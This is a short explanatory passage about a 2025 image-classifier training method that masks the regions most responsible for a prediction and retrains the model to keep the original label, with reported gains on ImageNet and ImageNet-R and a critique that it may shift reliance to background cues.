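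The method in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into regions and searches for those whose removal moves the model's prediction furthest towards a competing class, such as from goose to coot. It then blurs or fills in these regions and trains the model to still give the original label, so that the model has to use other evidence. For one model, accuracy rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

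The method does not distinguish spurious regions from core ones. If the network already relies on the goose, hiding the goose and keeping the label could teach it to use the lake. Chen and colleagues reject edits that remove too much of an image's meaning, which should limit this risk. However, higher accuracy on ImageNet-R could mean either that the network now relies more on the animal or only that it has learned to use several cues instead of one.
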